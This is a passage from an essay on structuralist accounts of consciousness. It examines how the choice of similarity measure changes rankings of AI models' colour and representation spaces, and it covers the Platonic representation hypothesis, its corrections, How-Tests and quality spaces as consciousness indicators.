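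A second measure gave a different order. It scored how much closer each chip's state lay to states in its own category than to states in the nearest other category. A version of CLIP came first, with 0.18, and the larger MAE was next to last, with 0.07. But the uncertainty ranges for these two scores overlap, as they do for most of the encoders, so this is weak evidence of a reversal.

The models' ranking also depended on how the researchers displayed the chips. On flat patches, the larger SigLIP model scored 0.51 and the larger CLIP model 0.39. On shaded spheres, SigLIP scored 0.48 and CLIP 0.53. Both comparisons used the same measure, so the criterion did not cause the change in ranking.

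Igali and Shamoi mention another study, by Wickramanayaka and Oizumi, that compared 16 networks with people's direct judgments of colour similarity. CLIP seemed to come closest to the fine structure of those judgments. The two studies suggest that MAEs are more human-like when measured by the overlap of colour categories, and CLIP when measured by judged similarity. But the studies used different human data, so they do not show that changing the measure alone would reverse the networks' ranking.

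A colour-naming test can give a different verdict from a comparison of similarity structures. *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues* (2026) reports where 162 models that match images with text placed 100 words in colour space. Many placed them much less accurately than people do. A model with exactly the human similarity structure could fail this test if it attached the wrong words to its colours. A model could also pass if its structure differed from the human one only among colours that none of the words name.

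### Whether models converge

The largest dispute over criteria concerns whether AI models are coming to represent the world in the same way. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that models' internal states become more alike as the models grow more capable, even when one model processes images and the other text. If their structure became more alike in whatever sense determines phenomenal character, structuralists could expect advanced models to have increasingly similar experiences, provided they had any.

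Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, repeated the analysis. They used 1,024 images with accompanying text, 12 language models and 17 vision models, giving 204 pairs. For each pair, they compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and kept the highest score, as Huh and colleagues had done.

Gröger and colleagues found two ways in which larger models get higher scores without being more alike. Deeper models have more layers, so the highest of many scores is more likely to be high by chance. And measures that use all the distances rise with the number of dimensions. If two systems' states are unrelated and vary equally in all *d* dimensions, the expected CKA for *n* stimuli is roughly

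*d* / (*n* + *d*)

With 1,024 stimuli and 4,096 dimensions, unrelated systems score about 0.8. With only 100 colours, they score about 0.98.

Random states in thousands of dimensions all lie at nearly the same distance from one another. Two random arrangements of 100 colours therefore have nearly the same proportions, even though the rankings of their distances are unrelated. A structuralist who accepts approximate sameness up to scale would have to say that the two systems have nearly the same colour structure.

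Gröger and colleagues corrected the scores by shuffling the pairing of images and texts many times and recalculating the highest score each time. They subtracted the level that only 5% of the shuffles exceeded, then rescaled the rest so that a perfect match still scores 1. If that level is 0.8, a raw score of 0.9 becomes 0.5.

The correction changed the result for some measures and not others. The correlation between CKA and the capability of the language model fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and the correlation for Procrustes distance fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For the overlap between each item's ten nearest neighbours in the two models, it stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart the neighbours are or on the overall geometry. The correction removed most of the evidence that models become more alike in overall geometry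 as they grow, but it does not show that they have no overall geometry in common.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores the sizes of distances, while CKA is global and uses them. The paper therefore tests a global measure that ignores sizes. For each model, the measure links pairs of the 1,024 items in order of distance, closest first, skipping any pair already connected through other links, until 1,023 links join all the items in a tree. The score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common.

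All 204 pairs of models scored above chance on this measure, and scores generally rose with model size, as they did for neighbour overlap. You et al. then added a penalty for differences in distance. After removing the unit of distance, they gave each shared link or neighbour a weight of *e*^(−|log(*d*/*d′*)|/*τ*), where *d* and *d′* are its distances in the two models and a smaller *τ* makes the test stricter. The last two columns of the table show how much of the original score remained.

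| *τ* | Weight if one distance is 10% longer | Neighbour overlap | Tree overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Scores rose less with model size under stricter tests. You et al. conclude that the main contrast is between which items are related and how far apart they are, not between local and global structure. They found the same pattern in models of video and text.

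However, the models disagree only moderately about distances. The three figures for neighbour overlap are about what we would expect if shared neighbours were on average 17% farther away in one model than in the other, with small mismatches the most common. Mismatches of that size rule out strict sameness up to scale, but perhaps not a graded version of it. They are not strong evidence of agreement either, since the distances to an item's nearest neighbours may all be similar anyway.

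In terms of the five criteria, the models have been converging on part of a rank order. Neighbour overlap and the tree both depend only on how the distances rank by length, so two systems with the same ranking would score 1 on both. But two systems could score 1 on both without having the same ranking. The tree uses only 1,023 of the 523,776 distances between the 1,024 items, so models could have the same tree and differ on most other comparisons.

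Comparing trees can miss the difference between a closed ring of hues and an open line. For 20 hues, the person's ring has 20 links between neighbours, but the tree keeps only 19, because the last link would join hues that are already connected. The open machine's line also has 19 links. If one of the person's steps is slightly longer than the others, and the machine's line is cut there, the two trees are identical, so the open machine gets a perfect score even though it fails all five criteria in the first table.

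Neighbour overlap can also favour the open machine. The next comparison uses 20 evenly spaced hues and counts the two nearest neighbours of each.

| Machine | Neighbour overlap with the person | CKA with the person |
|---|---|---|
| Stretched | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Open | 0.95 | 0.43 |

In the open machine, only the two hues at the ends of the line lose a neighbour. In the stretched machine, eight hues near the narrow ends of the ellipse lose one, because their neighbours on the ring are now farther away than some other hue. The open machine is therefore more human-like by neighbour overlap, while the stretched one is more human-like by CKA. Although the example was constructed to produce this reversal, it shows that evidence of convergence on neighbours is not enough to establish convergence on the other criteria, even topology.

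Research on why models converge has begun to adopt the local measures. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) accepts Gröger and colleagues' finding and uses a score based on how highly nearest neighbours in one model rank by closeness in another. To explain convergence, it uses artificial languages that share higher-level grammatical rules but differ in lower-level ones. This may explain how two language models come to agree on neighbours, but none of these convergence studies tests whether the shared structure is the one people experience.

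### Rankings by likeness to the brain

Researchers also rank networks by how well their states match recordings from the brain. Gröger and colleagues cite work by Soni and colleagues (2024) in which the choice of similarity measure strongly affected conclusions about which models best match the brain. If a structuralist used such a ranking to decide which machine's experiences would be most like ours, the answer could depend on the measure.

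The stretched and compressed machines show how this can happen. We can treat the person's hue ring as the arrangement of activity patterns in a brain area. One measure is how much of the variation in a machine's states a linear map from the brain patterns can predict. This is 100% for the stretched machine and 67% for the compressed one, whose states spread into dimensions that the brain patterns lack. CKA ranks the machines in the opposite order, with 0.73 for the stretched machine and 0.98 for the compressed one.

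The verdict also depends on the direction of prediction. A map from machine to brain can predict the brain patterns perfectly from either machine, so the two machines score equally. Gröger and colleagues note that, with many dimensions, such regressions can produce high scores for models that are not brain-like.

However, a change in ranking need not mean a change in criterion, since Klabunde and colleagues found that measures with the same criterion can give different results.

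### What How-Tests assume

In *How-tests for consciousness and direct neurophenomenal structuralism*, Fink defines a How-Test as using facts about a person's brain to predict how an experience is for that person. The researcher has to state in advance which neural structure corresponds to which structure in experience, and then uses differences between people's brains to predict differences in their experience of the same stimulus.

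Fink's examples concern V1. When each eye sees a different image, people experience one image at a time, and the change from one to the other can sweep across the visual field like a wave. Researchers predicted that the wave would take longer in people with a larger V1, because the signal has farther to travel. Others predicted the strength of size illusions from the area of V1. For example, they predicted that people with a smaller V1 would experience a stronger Ebbinghaus illusion, in which a circle looks larger or smaller depending on the circles around it.

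Fink requires a map from distances and dimensions in experience onto distances and dimensions in the brain, so that a specific degree of change in one comes with a specific degree of change in the other. Topological equivalence is not enough for this, but the proportions need not be the same. For example, a rule that took the square root of every neural distance would also assign a specific degree of experienced change to each degree of neural change. Fink's wording therefore leaves open whether the two structures must be the same up to scale or whether it is enough that a fixed rule relates their distances and preserves their rank order.

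The V1 studies treat absolute size as relevant. If Bob's V1 is a uniformly enlarged copy of Ann's, the two have the same structure under the criterion of sameness up to scale, but both predictions imply that Bob's experience will differ from Ann's. The comparison has a natural unit because signals travel at roughly the same speed in different brains, so a longer path takes more time. Signals do not travel the distance between two patterns of activation in a network, so a How-Test on a network would need some other reason to treat size as relevant.

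The studies also test much less than the map that Fink describes. Each relates one neural measurement to one feature of experience across a group of people. A result in the predicted direction shows that the two are correlated, but not that the neural structure reproduces the distances in a whole quality space.

Fink limits How-Tests to people whose consciousness is not in dispute. For a machine, someone would first have to settle whether it can be conscious, and Fink thinks that almost any indicator of this can be gamed. A researcher could still use the distances in one layer of a language model to predict its colour ratings. Success would show that those distances help to explain the ratings, but it would count as a test of experience only if the ratings were reports of experience.

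Requiring a hypothesis in advance would also exclude some common methods. Fink does not count even accurate predictions from trained pattern classifiers as How-Tests, because nobody has specified beforehand which neural structure should correspond to the experience. The same objection applies to fitting a linear map to colour data, or to searching every layer of a network for the best match. To run a How-Test on a machine, researchers would have to specify the layer, the distance measure and the criterion before making the comparison.

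### A quality space as a sign of consciousness

A checklist for consciousness in AI could count a quality space as one of its indicators. That would mean using a theory of what experiences are like to judge whether a system has any. If the indicator required only some space in which similar stimuli produce similar states, all five machines in the first table could pass. So could a digital camera, whose recorded values change gradually as the colour in front of it changes. Such an indicator requires only continuity and involves no comparison with a person.

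If the item required a space like the human one, it would need a criterion of sameness, and the verdicts on the machines would again depend on the criterion chosen. The stretched machine would pass by linear equivalence and fail by rank order. The item would also count against any animal whose colours were arranged differently from ours, although a different arrangement is no evidence that the animal sees nothing.
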